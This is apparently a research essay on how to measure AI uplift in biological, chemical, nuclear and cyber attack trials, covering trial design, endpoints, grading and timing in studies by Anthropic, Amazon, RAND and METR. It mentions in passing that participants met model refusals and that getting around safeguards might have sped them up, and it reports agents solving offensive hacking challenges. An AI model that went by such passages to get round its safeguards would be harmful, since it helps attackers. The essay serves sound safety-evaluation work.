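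On the other hand, volunteers may be more capable than the people they represent. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most laboratory studies will recruit college students, who are likely to be already motivated and familiar with AI. A would-be attacker might be less capable, and would have to work in secret without a supervised laboratory. We don't know which of these differences is larger. We also don't know how they affect the ratio, since persistence could help people without AI as much as people with it.

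### Whether novices or experts matter more

Evaluators have often tested novices because they are easier to find. Critics argue that testing novices is a poor way to detect danger early, because people with training know what to ask a model and can tell when it is wrong, so they should benefit from a new capability first. If a company waits for novices to succeed in a trial before it strengthens its safeguards, experts may already have had dangerous help for some time.

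The critics also point to past attackers. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But these cases are weak evidence of who would try once AI had removed part of the difficulty, because they come from a time when hardly anyone without training could get that far.

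The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a large scale, a population of 300 million that included 200,000 people with a doctorate in biology would contain about 300 such novices and 0.2 such experts, assuming the same rate in both groups. If AI raised each expert's chance of success by ten percentage points, it would add 0.02 expected attacks. Raising each novice's chance by one in 15,000 would add the same number.

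No feasible trial could detect a rise of one in 15,000. A trial in which novices show no measurable gain can therefore rule out a large uplift, but it can't show that novices pose less danger than experts. The calculation depends on a guess that both groups contain the same share of would-be killers, and it leaves out the greater damage an expert might do. Some experts already have the knowledge and the laboratory, so they would gain little from a model.

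There is little direct evidence. In a 2024 trial with GPT-4, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks. With the model, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is long out of date. Anthropic has since run written trials with biologists.

I think the argument about timing is the better guide to what evaluators should measure next, and it applies to technical users as much as to experts. Somebody with a degree in biology or chemistry who uses AI well has fewer gaps to fill than a novice, and there are many more such people than virologists. But a company still has to test the people its own threshold describes. OpenAI's High level for biological weapons refers to novices, so a trial of experts alone could not settle whether a model has reached it.

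Expert trials are harder to run. METR's post explains that expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and dangerous subjects need closer oversight. It recommends starting pilot studies now.

### Comparing experts with themselves

Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners. A researcher with three years of cell culture experience and a professor with twenty years in virology may both qualify as experts. If an evaluator splits twenty such people into two groups, the stronger ones may end up in the same group by chance. Random assignment would balance the groups fairly well with a hundred people, but Liu and colleagues scored no more than 13 experts on any task.

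One proposed solution is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with the internet alone and a matched task with the internet and the AI. Half start with the AI and half without it. The evaluator then compares each person's two results, so differences in skill between experts matter much less. *Assessing Subgroup Heterogeneity in Carryover Effects* (2026) explains that crossover studies can also detect an effect with fewer people.

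Medical researchers already test AI by having the same experts work with and without it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists each judged the same 658 cases both ways. The researchers randomised the order and left four weeks between rounds. This produced 10,528 diagnoses and let the researchers compare each pathologist's diagnoses of the same case with and without AI.

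Researchers alternate whether analysts work with or without AI first, because people improve with practice. Suppose an analyst needs 20 hours for a bus report without AI and 10 with it, and that practice cuts the time for a second report by 20%. Analysts who start without AI take 20 hours and then 8, a ratio of 2.5. Those who start with AI take 10 hours and then 16, a ratio of 1.6. Averaged over both orders, the unaided report takes 18 hours and the assisted one 9, which gives the correct ratio of 2.

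This works only if the first task helps equally in both orders. The analysts might learn a method from the AI and keep using it without the AI, so that their later unaided report takes 12 hours instead of 16. The unaided average would then fall to 16 hours and the measured ratio to about 1.8. This lasting influence, called a carryover effect, would lead the evaluator to understate the AI's contribution, because the baseline would include some of the AI's help.

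In crossover drug trials, researchers wait for the first drug to leave the body before giving the second. *Assessing Subgroup Heterogeneity in Carryover Effects* lists a stable or reversible outcome among the conditions for a valid crossover. Learning often isn't reversible. A pathologist may forget most of 658 slides in a month, but a biologist who has learned how to solve a problem will still know how a month later. The ten people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions switched between conditions, so they could apply what they had learned from a model to a later question without AI.

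Evaluators can avoid repeating a task by using two similar ones, but one may be harder than the other. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) addresses this by varying both the order of the tasks and whether AI is used first or second. Its programmers completed one task with AI and another without. The researchers randomly assigned them to four sequences, so that each task appeared equally often with AI and without, and equally often first and second. This averages out differences in difficulty, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if starting with AI affects the second task differently from starting without it.

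People also drop out between sessions. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) enrolled 68 participants for two sessions 28 days apart. Seven of the 34 who started without AI and ten of the 34 who started with it did not return, which left 51 to analyse. If those who found the work hardest were most likely to leave, the remaining participants would no longer represent the original group. The researchers found no detectable carryover between sessions (p = 0.554), but a study of 51 people could easily miss a modest effect.

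A crossover would be hardest to run for the long laboratory projects that matter most in biosecurity. Hong and colleagues' trial lasted eight weeks, so having each participant complete both conditions would take sixteen weeks, plus any gap between them. Few experts could spare that long, and AI companies released four new leading models during the eight-week trial. For now, the design suits tasks that take hours or days.

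## Setting the quality bar

The work measured on both sides of a cost ratio has to meet the same quality bar, but the ratio also depends on how high that bar is. The table gives invented hours for three versions of the bus report.

| Standard | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough draft | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Draft for discussion | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Report the council can publish | 20 | 10 | 2 |

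In this example the AI produces a draft quickly, but staff still have to check the figures and correct the mistakes, so the ratio falls as the standard rises. On other tasks the ratio could rise with the standard, such as when hardly anyone can reach the highest standard without the AI. The worst error is to compare times from different rows, because they are times for different jobs. An evaluator who divides the 20 hours for a publishable report by the one hour for a rough draft gets a ratio of 20, ten times the true figure.

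For many harmful tasks only a high bar makes sense, because a plan with one fatal mistake may be useless to an attacker.

### Measuring the time to a fixed standard

One way to hold quality equal is to measure how long each group takes to reach the same result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot of this method. METR randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which gave an AI model extra training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

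A program's running time is a convenient measure of quality because nobody has to grade it. The slower group had also reached the standard, so METR had both of the times it needed to calculate the ratio. If it had only compared the programs after eight hours, it would have learned which group's ran faster, but not how much work the better model saved. A lower standard, such as what the Opus 4.6 users had reached after two hours, might have given a different ratio, as in the bus example.

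The 1.8 figure compares two models, not work with and without AI, and it comes from a single task. METR published it with a 95% confidence interval in a research note, a format that gets less review than its main research posts.

METR had reasons for giving everyone the same task and for not including a group without AI. AI changes what people choose to work on, so if participants could pick their own tasks, the result would depend on their choices as well as on the model. METR (2026) argued in May that uplift should be smallest on the tasks people did before they had AI and largest on the tasks they do now. People have also become reluctant to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that more and more software developers were refusing to join a METR experiment for this reason.

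Evaluators can also hold quality equal by counting only the tasks that every group completed. Anthropic did this in a harmless test of its model Opus 4.7. On the four tasks that both human teams completed, the team without AI took 361 minutes in total, the team with Claude took 181, and Opus 4.7 took less than ten by itself. This method leaves out every task that either human team failed to complete, and AI may have made the most difference on those tasks.

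### How the choice of endpoint changes the headline

Most uplift studies stop after a set period and compare what people have produced, rather than measuring how long people take to reach a fixed standard. Researchers therefore have to choose an endpoint, the outcome on which they compare the groups.

Suppose five people write the bus report with the AI and five without it, and a grader marks each report out of 100. The people without the AI get 30, 45, 55, 65 and 75. Those with it get 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90.

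| Endpoint | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark | 54 | 75 | 1.4 |
| At least 50 marks | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.7 |
| At least 70 marks | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 |
| At least 80 marks | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Infinite |

Every row uses the same ten reports. An evaluator who chose the endpoint after seeing the marks could report almost any amount of uplift. To prevent this, researchers often register their main endpoint before a study begins.

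Hong and colleagues did so for their eight-week laboratory trial with novices. The group with AI did no better on the main endpoint, which was completing all three core tasks, but the results look different for most of the individual tasks. The table combines the trial's main result with the rates for each task from a summary by Active Site, the research organisation that ran the trial.

| Endpoint | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
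|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.5 |
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.4 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the difference in growing cells came closest (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also analysed the 128 people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 79.7% of AI users and 62.5% of the others succeeded at growing cells, a significant difference (p = 0.025). That result is weak evidence that AI helps novices in the laboratory, because the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and they had planned to rely mainly on the results for all 153 people.

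The endpoint that combines the core tasks is closest to real harm, because a person who fails any of them doesn't end up with a virus. It is also the noisiest. Active Site explains that when only about 6% of people succeed, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.2.

The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Fewer people succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is therefore some evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but hardly any against a moderate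 one.

The low success rate was also useful for designing later trials. In METR's post about the trial, one of the people who ran it says experts had previously disagreed a great deal about what novices could do in a laboratory without AI. Now that the rate has been measured, designers can choose a standard that more people will reach.

Researchers sometimes have to change the bar during a study. Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original after the laboratory work had ended, because participants had received too little material to reach it. They based the new amount on what their own staff could achieve. The change would be suspect if they had known which group it favoured, but they made it before finding out who had used AI.

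### Partial credit and fatal mistakes

When few people finish a task, researchers can learn more by giving credit for partial progress. Hong and colleagues set an easier standard for each task, called a milestone. More people reached the milestone with AI than without it on every task except producing a virus. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

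That is weaker evidence that AI helped than it looks, because the steps aren't independent. Somebody who never starts a task also fails every later step, so a group that starts more often will tend to stay ahead. A better test uses one result per person, the furthest step they reached. This analysis gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI users got further.

Whether this progress matters depends on what would have happened next. Hong and colleagues argue that people who reach the later steps are more likely to finish eventually, so a lead at week eight could become a higher success rate by week twelve. That seems plausible if the remaining steps are much like the earlier ones. But if the last step is the hard one, more people will just get stuck there. In the DNA task, AI users led at every step except the last, where they trailed slightly.

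A step can also be too easy to pass. For the DNA task, participants had to choose the right materials from a list. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 went on to produce the right result, so most people seemed to know what to do but lack the manual skill.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They report that many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right, so requesting the right materials didn't show that a person knew which ones to use. The team therefore looked at what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination, and another four had used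 the right materials with the wrong method. Only 29 people could have succeeded, and the 12 who did make up 41% of them, compared with 21% of the original 56.

The transcripts suggest that the models were part of the problem, because they often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and cope much better with poorly written questions. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. This seems likely, though good advice still has to lead to good laboratory work. The 41% describes only people who had AI, so it doesn't measure uplift. It may also overstate how well the group as a whole would have done, because the people who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the bench even with the right ones.

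With partial credit, a plan can also earn most of the marks and still be certain to fail. In its recent trials, Anthropic deals with this by counting fatal mistakes separately. The April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a virology laboratory protocol. Graders marked each protocol on a 96-point scale and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

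| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

If a protocol counts as a success only when it has no critical failures, every group's success rate was zero, and the ratio of success rates is undefined. The groups still differed in their average number of critical failures, which was about a third lower for biologists with Mythos Preview than for those with Opus 4.6. The protocols written with Mythos Preview were also significantly better than those of six biologists who had only the internet. However, the best protocol written with each model had two critical failures.

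Biologists with Opus 4.5 made fewer fatal mistakes than those with the newer Opus 4.6, but this is weak evidence that the newer model was less helpful. Participants in the earlier trial could spread their 16 hours over four days, while those in the later trial had three days, and Anthropic warns that such differences may have affected the results. With ten people in each group, chance could also account for much of the gap.

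Anthropic had said it would consider the result notable if the people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, a tenth of the possible total. This bar doesn't refer to the control group, so excellent biologists might meet it without any help from the model, and a weak group might miss it even after a great deal of help. An average of 1.8 critical failures would still leave most protocols unusable, so the bar makes more sense as an early warning than as a test of whether people can do the job.

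### The ceiling on a score ratio

In Anthropic's 2025 trial with Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric listing the points a good answer should cover. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4 in a table of earlier research.

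These are score ratios, so the control group's score caps them:

highest possible ratio = 100% ÷ control group's score

| Control group's score | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 40% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 |

A ratio of 2.53 is therefore possible only if the control group scored less than 40%. If the control group had scored 50%, even a model that led everyone to a perfect plan would have had a ratio of only 2, making it look less dangerous than Opus 4.

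Because scores cannot exceed 100%, a threshold written as a ratio of the AI group's score to the control group's can become impossible to reach. If a company sets the threshold at 5, no model can reach it once the control group scores more than 20%. The control score may rise for reasons that have little to do with the model, such as more capable recruits, a more generous rubric or better material on the web. If it rises from 20% to 40% between two trials and the AI group gets full marks both times, the ratio falls from 5 to 2.5.

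A rubric that gives many marks for things anyone can look up also keeps the ratio of scores with AI to scores without it low. If 40 of the 100 marks on the bus report are for listing the routes and the timetable, almost everyone will get them, and the ratio can't go much above 2.5 however much the AI helps with the analysis. Removing those marks would raise the ratio without changing anybody's work.

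The 2026 virology trial had a fairly low control score. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of third-party notes on the system card, summarizes Anthropic's chart and gives average scores of 0.27 out of 1 for the control group and 0.68 for Mythos Preview working alone. The ratio is 2.5, and with that control score it could not have exceeded 3.7. The ratio for Opus 4 a year earlier was almost the same, but this doesn't show that nothing had changed, because the two trials differed in task, rubric and participants, and the newer figure is for a model without a human user.

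Counting mistakes instead of points can make the same difference between groups look much larger. If the control group gets 80% of the points and the AI group 95%, the score ratio is only 1.19. But the control group missed 20% and the AI group 5%, so the control group made four times as many mistakes. When every mistake is hard to fix, the mistake ratio may be closer to the difference in work. Readers can calculate either ratio from the two groups' scores, but they can't recover the scores from one ratio.

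A cost ratio has no such ceiling, because people without the AI might need any number of hours to reach the same standard.

### How large a gain has to be

Amazon chose a different rule for a study it published in July 2026, one of the largest of its kind. The company's threshold refers to "material" uplift, so its researchers first had to decide how large a gain would count as material. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for invented scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and nobody carried out any part of a plan.

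Participants in the study's chemical, biological and radiological parts needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant science, but could not have finished a degree major or minor in it. Work or hobby experience could count as equivalent to being partway through such a degree. The nuclear part had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered.

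Amazon's researchers excluded people below the minimum because they thought these people couldn't act on a model's instructions. They excluded people above the maximum because they could already plan an attack, and argued that including them would inflate the measured effect. This last argument is doubtful, because if both groups contained trained people, both groups' scores would rise and the difference between them could just as well shrink. A more convincing reason to exclude trained people is that Amazon's threshold refers to non-experts.

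Participants fell into three groups. The first wrote a plan in a six-hour session with only internet search, then had another four hours on a second day to revise it with the model. The second wrote a plan with internet search and stopped there. The third had the model from the start. The researchers could compare the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two to measure how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch. They could also measure how much it helped people improve a plan they already had.

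For the model to count as giving material uplift, at least one of the graders' measures had to meet two conditions:

- The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons.
- The gain was at least 10% of the range of the scale, such as ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%.

The gain had to reach a minimum size and be statistically significant, both for writing plans from scratch and for revising them. Requiring a minimum gain is sensible because even a trivial difference becomes significant in a large enough study. Requiring significance guards against mistaking a large chance difference between small groups for a real one.

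The study reports that the rule was met only in the radiological part. In describing that result, it mentions a significant gain only for plans written from scratch, although the rule also requires one for revised plans. Amazon then trained the model further and changed its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a second round of tests.

Graders also rated many of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level in the quality of their instruction.

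| Part of the study | AI-assisted plans rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

"Most chemical plans reached expert level" and "the model gave no material uplift for chemical weapons" are both accurate headlines for this study. They differ because the second rests on measures that compared the groups, while the expert-level rating has no baseline. Graders assessed expert level only for plans that people had written or revised with the model, so we don't know how many plans from the internet-only group would have reached it.

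The comparison for revised plans also doesn't control for extra time. People who revised their plans had the model and four more hours, but no group spent those hours revising with internet search alone. Any improvement could therefore be due partly to the extra time, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. The separate test on plans written from scratch gives some protection against a false alarm, though.

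A minimum gain measured in points also treats low and high scores differently. If graders raise their estimate of a plan's chance of success from 50% to 60%, the gain passes the test although success is only 1.2 times as likely, while a rise from 2% to 11% fails although success is more than five times as likely. Many estimates in the study were low. Technical graders gave AI-assisted biological plans an average chance of 2.6% of causing mass casualties. Even if the model had tripled that chance, the gain would have fallen far short of ten points. A difference avoids the ceiling of a score ratio but can miss large relative changes near zero, so readers will want to see both groups' scores here as well.

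### Grading plans that nobody carries out

Written plans need human graders, unlike programs, which a computer can time. Amazon used 67 experts, who did not know whether a plan's author had used AI, and staff removed remarks that would have revealed it. Two technical experts and two experts on the operations of criminals and terrorists graded each plan. If two graders differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 points on a percentage scale, another expert graded the plan. The researchers then averaged the grades.

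An average can hide disagreement among graders about what they are judging. The technical experts' estimate for biological plans was 2.6%, but the operational experts put the same probability at 19.6%, more than seven times as high. Amazon's researchers used the lower figure in a supplementary test of how reliably plans would succeed, which put the biological plans below the study's 4% threshold for mass casualties. The higher figure would have put them above it. Using the lower figure makes sense if a plan must satisfy both kinds of expert to work, but a company that wanted to be cautious about releasing a model might prefer the higher one.

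The instructions to graders are also part of the quality bar. Amazon asked graders to judge each stage of a plan as if all the earlier stages had succeeded, so a plan could earn high marks for its later stages even if it would have failed at the start. Separate ratings of the whole plan partly offset this. Amazon also told graders not to penalise brief notes if they felt fairly sure that the author could have supplied the details with more time. This is fair to people who had only six hours, but two graders may give the same notes different marks if they disagree about what the author knew.

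Graders sometimes have to judge the uplift itself. In another trial in its April 2026 system card, Anthropic asked ten biologists with doctorates to spend up to 16 hours each writing plans for a biological catastrophe. All ten had Mythos Preview, so outside experts estimated from the finished text how much the model had contributed. They rated no plan as both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Expert judgement may be the only option when a task is too unusual to have an established rubric, but it is a poor substitute for a comparison with people who didn't have the model, because an expert can recognise a good idea in a plan without knowing whether the writer would have found it without the model.

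Even perfect agreement among graders wouldn't show that a plan works. Amazon's researchers acknowledge that their experts' estimates are projections, since nobody can ethically test such plans. Anthropic likewise says that a large gap would remain between a protocol with full marks and success in the laboratory. The harmless DNA task in the Active Site trial gives a rough idea of how large the gap can be. Of the 29 AI users who ended up with the right materials and method, 17 still failed.

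This matters for cost because planning may be a small part of the job. Suppose the council needs 5 hours to plan a survey of bus passengers and 95 hours to carry it out. An AI that cuts the planning to 1 hour has a cost ratio of 5 for the plan, but only 100 ÷ 96, or 1.04, for the finished survey. If the AI's plan prevented a mistake that would have forced the council to repeat the survey, the saving would be far larger. Graders who see only the plan can't measure either effect.

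## Timing people at the task

After evaluators have settled the tools, the people and the quality bar, they still need to know how many hours the task takes. A timed baseline comes from watching comparable people do the task, but two careful evaluators could watch the same person and record very different times.

Suppose an analyst begins the council's bus report at nine on Monday and finishes at five on Friday. The 40 office hours in between might have gone like this:

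| Activity | Hours |
|---|---|
| Working on the report | 20 |
| Learning the mapping software | 6 |
| Waiting for the bus company's data, while doing other work | 10 |
| Lunch and breaks | 4 |

The report took 20, 26 or 40 hours, depending on what counts. For a cost ratio, the learning should count in full if the analyst will never use the software again, and only in part if it will help with later reports. The waiting adds nothing to the council's costs, because the analyst had other work to do. Waiting could matter a great deal to a criminal, though, because a longer project gives the police more time to discover it. Breaks matter less, as long as the evaluator treats them the same way in both groups.

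People working with AI also spend time waiting for the model's output. METR (2026) explained in a January note that measuring how much a model speeds up research would require recording how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking the output and writing code by hand. In its November pilot, METR counted only "active human time", which presumably leaves out periods when the model worked unattended. This rule matters more as models do more by themselves. If a person sets a model to work at 5 p.m. and collects the result at 9 a.m. the next day, the elapsed time is 16 hours, but the active time is perhaps 20 minutes.

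Time spent reading instructions can distort the measured effect of AI on short tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 timed attempts at software tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead pulls the ratio of time without AI to time with AI towards 1. If everyone reads for five minutes, and the work then takes five minutes without AI and one minute with it, the measured times are ten minutes and six. The ratio is 1.7, although AI made the work itself five times faster.

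### Person-hours and team time

Four people who work together for ten hours put in 40 person-hours. One person working alone might need more than 40 hours, because they would have to learn things that someone else on the team already knew. They might also need fewer, because they wouldn't have to attend meetings or explain the plan. An evaluator can't work out how long one person would take by multiplying the team's hours by its size, and would have to time people working alone.

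Mixing elapsed time with person-hours can hide the whole effect of an AI. If one person with a model does a four-person team's job in the same ten hours, the elapsed time hasn't changed, but the person-hours have fallen from 40 to 10.

The right unit also depends on the question. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could finish them all in an hour. This suits METR's goal of measuring how long a chain of connected work a model can handle. But someone paying for the answers would still have to buy 1,000 person-hours.

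Contests usually fix only the elapsed time. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour competition in which 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one of 36 challenges. The teams with AI completed significantly more of them. But a team of four could work up to 288 person-hours in that time, while one person could work at most 72. Teams were also not randomly assigned to use AI, so stronger hackers may have been more likely to enter with it.

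### RAND's trial with novices and technical users

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised cybersecurity trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges on practice systems. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest had no AI. RAND divided participants into novices and technical users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

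The challenges formed three chains, each representing a whole attack. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical users. Most differences in completion were not statistically significant.

RAND also compared how long people took to finish a challenge, counting only those who finished. Novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical users were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial is weak evidence that AI saved time, and weaker evidence that it sped up novices more than technical users. The trial had 157 participants, with fewer than 80 in each half, and the groups compared were smaller because RAND split participants by skill level and excluded those who hadn't finished.

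The times with AI also include time spent on refusals. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. The speed ratios therefore describe 2025 models with their safeguards on, and someone who knew how to get around them might have worked faster.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest it gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, instead of speeding up every step equally. If so, a single ratio such as 2.2 combines a large time saving at the start with a small one later, and would depend on how long the task was.

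### Why timing only the finishers misleads

Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start of a trial, but the people who finish the task may still differ between the groups, because the AI may change who finishes.

In this hypothetical, two groups of five analysts have the same mix of skills and a limit of 30 hours for the bus report. The AI halves everybody's time. The table shows how long each analyst would need without the limit.

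| Analyst | Hours without the AI | Hours with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 12 | 6 |
| Second | 18 | 9 |
| Third | 24 | 12 |
| Fourth | 40, so unfinished at 30 | 20 |
| Slowest | 56, so unfinished at 30 | 28 |

The true average times are 30 hours without the AI and 15 hours with it, a ratio of 2. But only three of the five people finish without the AI, in 18 hours on average, while all five finish with it. An evaluator who times only finishers will report a ratio of 1.2, because the two slow people who finish only with the AI raise the average for the AI group.

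The same comparison can also exaggerate how much the AI helps. Suppose the limit is 60 hours and everyone without the AI finishes, taking 30 hours on average. The AI saves nobody any work, and it gives the two slowest analysts bad advice that keeps them from finishing. The other three take 18 hours on average, as they would have without it, so the AI seems to make people 1.7 times faster.

In RAND's trial, more novices completed the easiest chain with AI than without it, so the finishers with AI probably included slower people. This suggests the true speed-up for novices was higher than 2.2. Technical users' completion rates differed less with and without AI, so the same distortion should be smaller for them. But with so few finishers, chance could easily matter more than this distortion in either group.

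### Censored times

The two analysts who were still working when the study stopped at 30 hours have censored times, meaning their times are known only to exceed 30 hours. Censored times are less informative than exact ones, but deleting them removes the slowest people from the average and lowers the baseline.

The table compares four ways of handling the two unfinished reports.

| Method | Hours without the AI | Hours with the AI | Ratio |
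|---|---|---|---|
| Let everyone finish | 30 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Leave out unfinished attempts | 18 | 15 | 1.2 |
| Count each unfinished attempt as 30 hours | 22.8 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Compare the middle person in each group | 24 | 12 | 2.0 |

Counting an unfinished attempt as 30 hours is better than dropping it, but it still underestimates the time needed. The median works well here because it is the same whether the slowest analyst would have needed 56 hours or 560. But it requires at least half of each group to finish, and it measures a typical person's time rather than the average cost.

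Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they handle it with survival analysis. For each hour of work, the method divides the number of people who finished in that hour by the number still working when it began. An evaluator can use these fractions to estimate how many people would not have finished after any number of hours up to the limit. A person who leaves after ten hours counts only for those ten hours.

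The method assumes that people who leave would have done about as well as those who stay. This is reasonable if they left for an unrelated reason, such as catching a train, but doubtful if they left because they were stuck. In that case, the estimated baseline will still be too low.

### When almost nobody finishes

No method can estimate a typical completion time if hardly anyone finishes. RAND ran into this problem when it repeated its challenges with AI agents, which carry out the steps themselves instead of advising a person in a chat. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using the publicly available Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The people in the earlier trial had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges,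 even with the chatbots of August 2025.

If a typical person needs more than eight hours for a task and an agent needs less than one, the agent is more than eight times as fast. An evaluator can't report an exact ratio, because eight hours is only a lower bound on the person's time. The true ratio might be 9 or 900, or the person might never succeed.

The lower bound is the time a participant spent on a challenge. It is eight hours only for someone who spent all eight on one challenge. For someone who split the day between two challenges, it is the time spent on each, and for someone who gave up after three hours, it is three hours.

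The hour given for the AI measures how long the agent took, not how long a novice would need to use it. RAND's researchers gave the agent simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process stopped responding. A novice would also have to install Claude Code, which Sperisen and colleagues admit some people would find daunting. In one case, a model saved time by building on another model's progress on the same system. To keep earlier progress from shortening later times, an evaluator has to restore the system before each attempt.

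These reservations could change the ratio, but would hardly change the conclusion that by April 2026 agents could quickly solve practice challenges that most people had failed to solve a few months earlier. Nobody was defending the practice systems, so the times would probably be longer against a target whose staff were watching.

An evaluator who needs an exact baseline could allow more time or recruit more skilled people. Experts might finish in a day, but a novice's time would still be unknown. The evaluator could also time separate steps that people can finish. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing on bottlenecks, where a small gain could lead fairly quickly to more successful attacks. The step times won't simply add up to a time for the whole task if most people would give up partway.

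### METR's timed software tasks

The most fully documented timed baselines come from METR, which uses them to calculate a model's time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model succeeds on 50% of attempts. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and it isn't a cost ratio. But a cost ratio uses the same kind of human hours, so it can share the time horizon's weaknesses.

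For the original version, published in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Most of the longer tasks came from the HCAST collection, which covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The professionals worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than others.

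On the tasks that Kwa and colleagues took from HCAST, 286 of about 460 attempts succeeded and passed METR's checks. Only those 286 counted towards the human times. In some of the other attempts, people had broken the rules, for example by using forbidden AI tools, but in many they had failed the task.

METR had two reasons for leaving out failures. Working out how the chance of success rises with time would have required far more attempts at each task. Many people also seemed to fail for reasons that wouldn't apply to a model, such as boredom, an interruption or a lack of the right expertise. METR's payment scheme contributed to these failures, because a person could often earn more by guessing quickly or giving up, then moving on to an easier task.

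Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that timing only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. The bias is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. A cost ratio based on these times would therefore be too low for long tasks, where the hours matter most.

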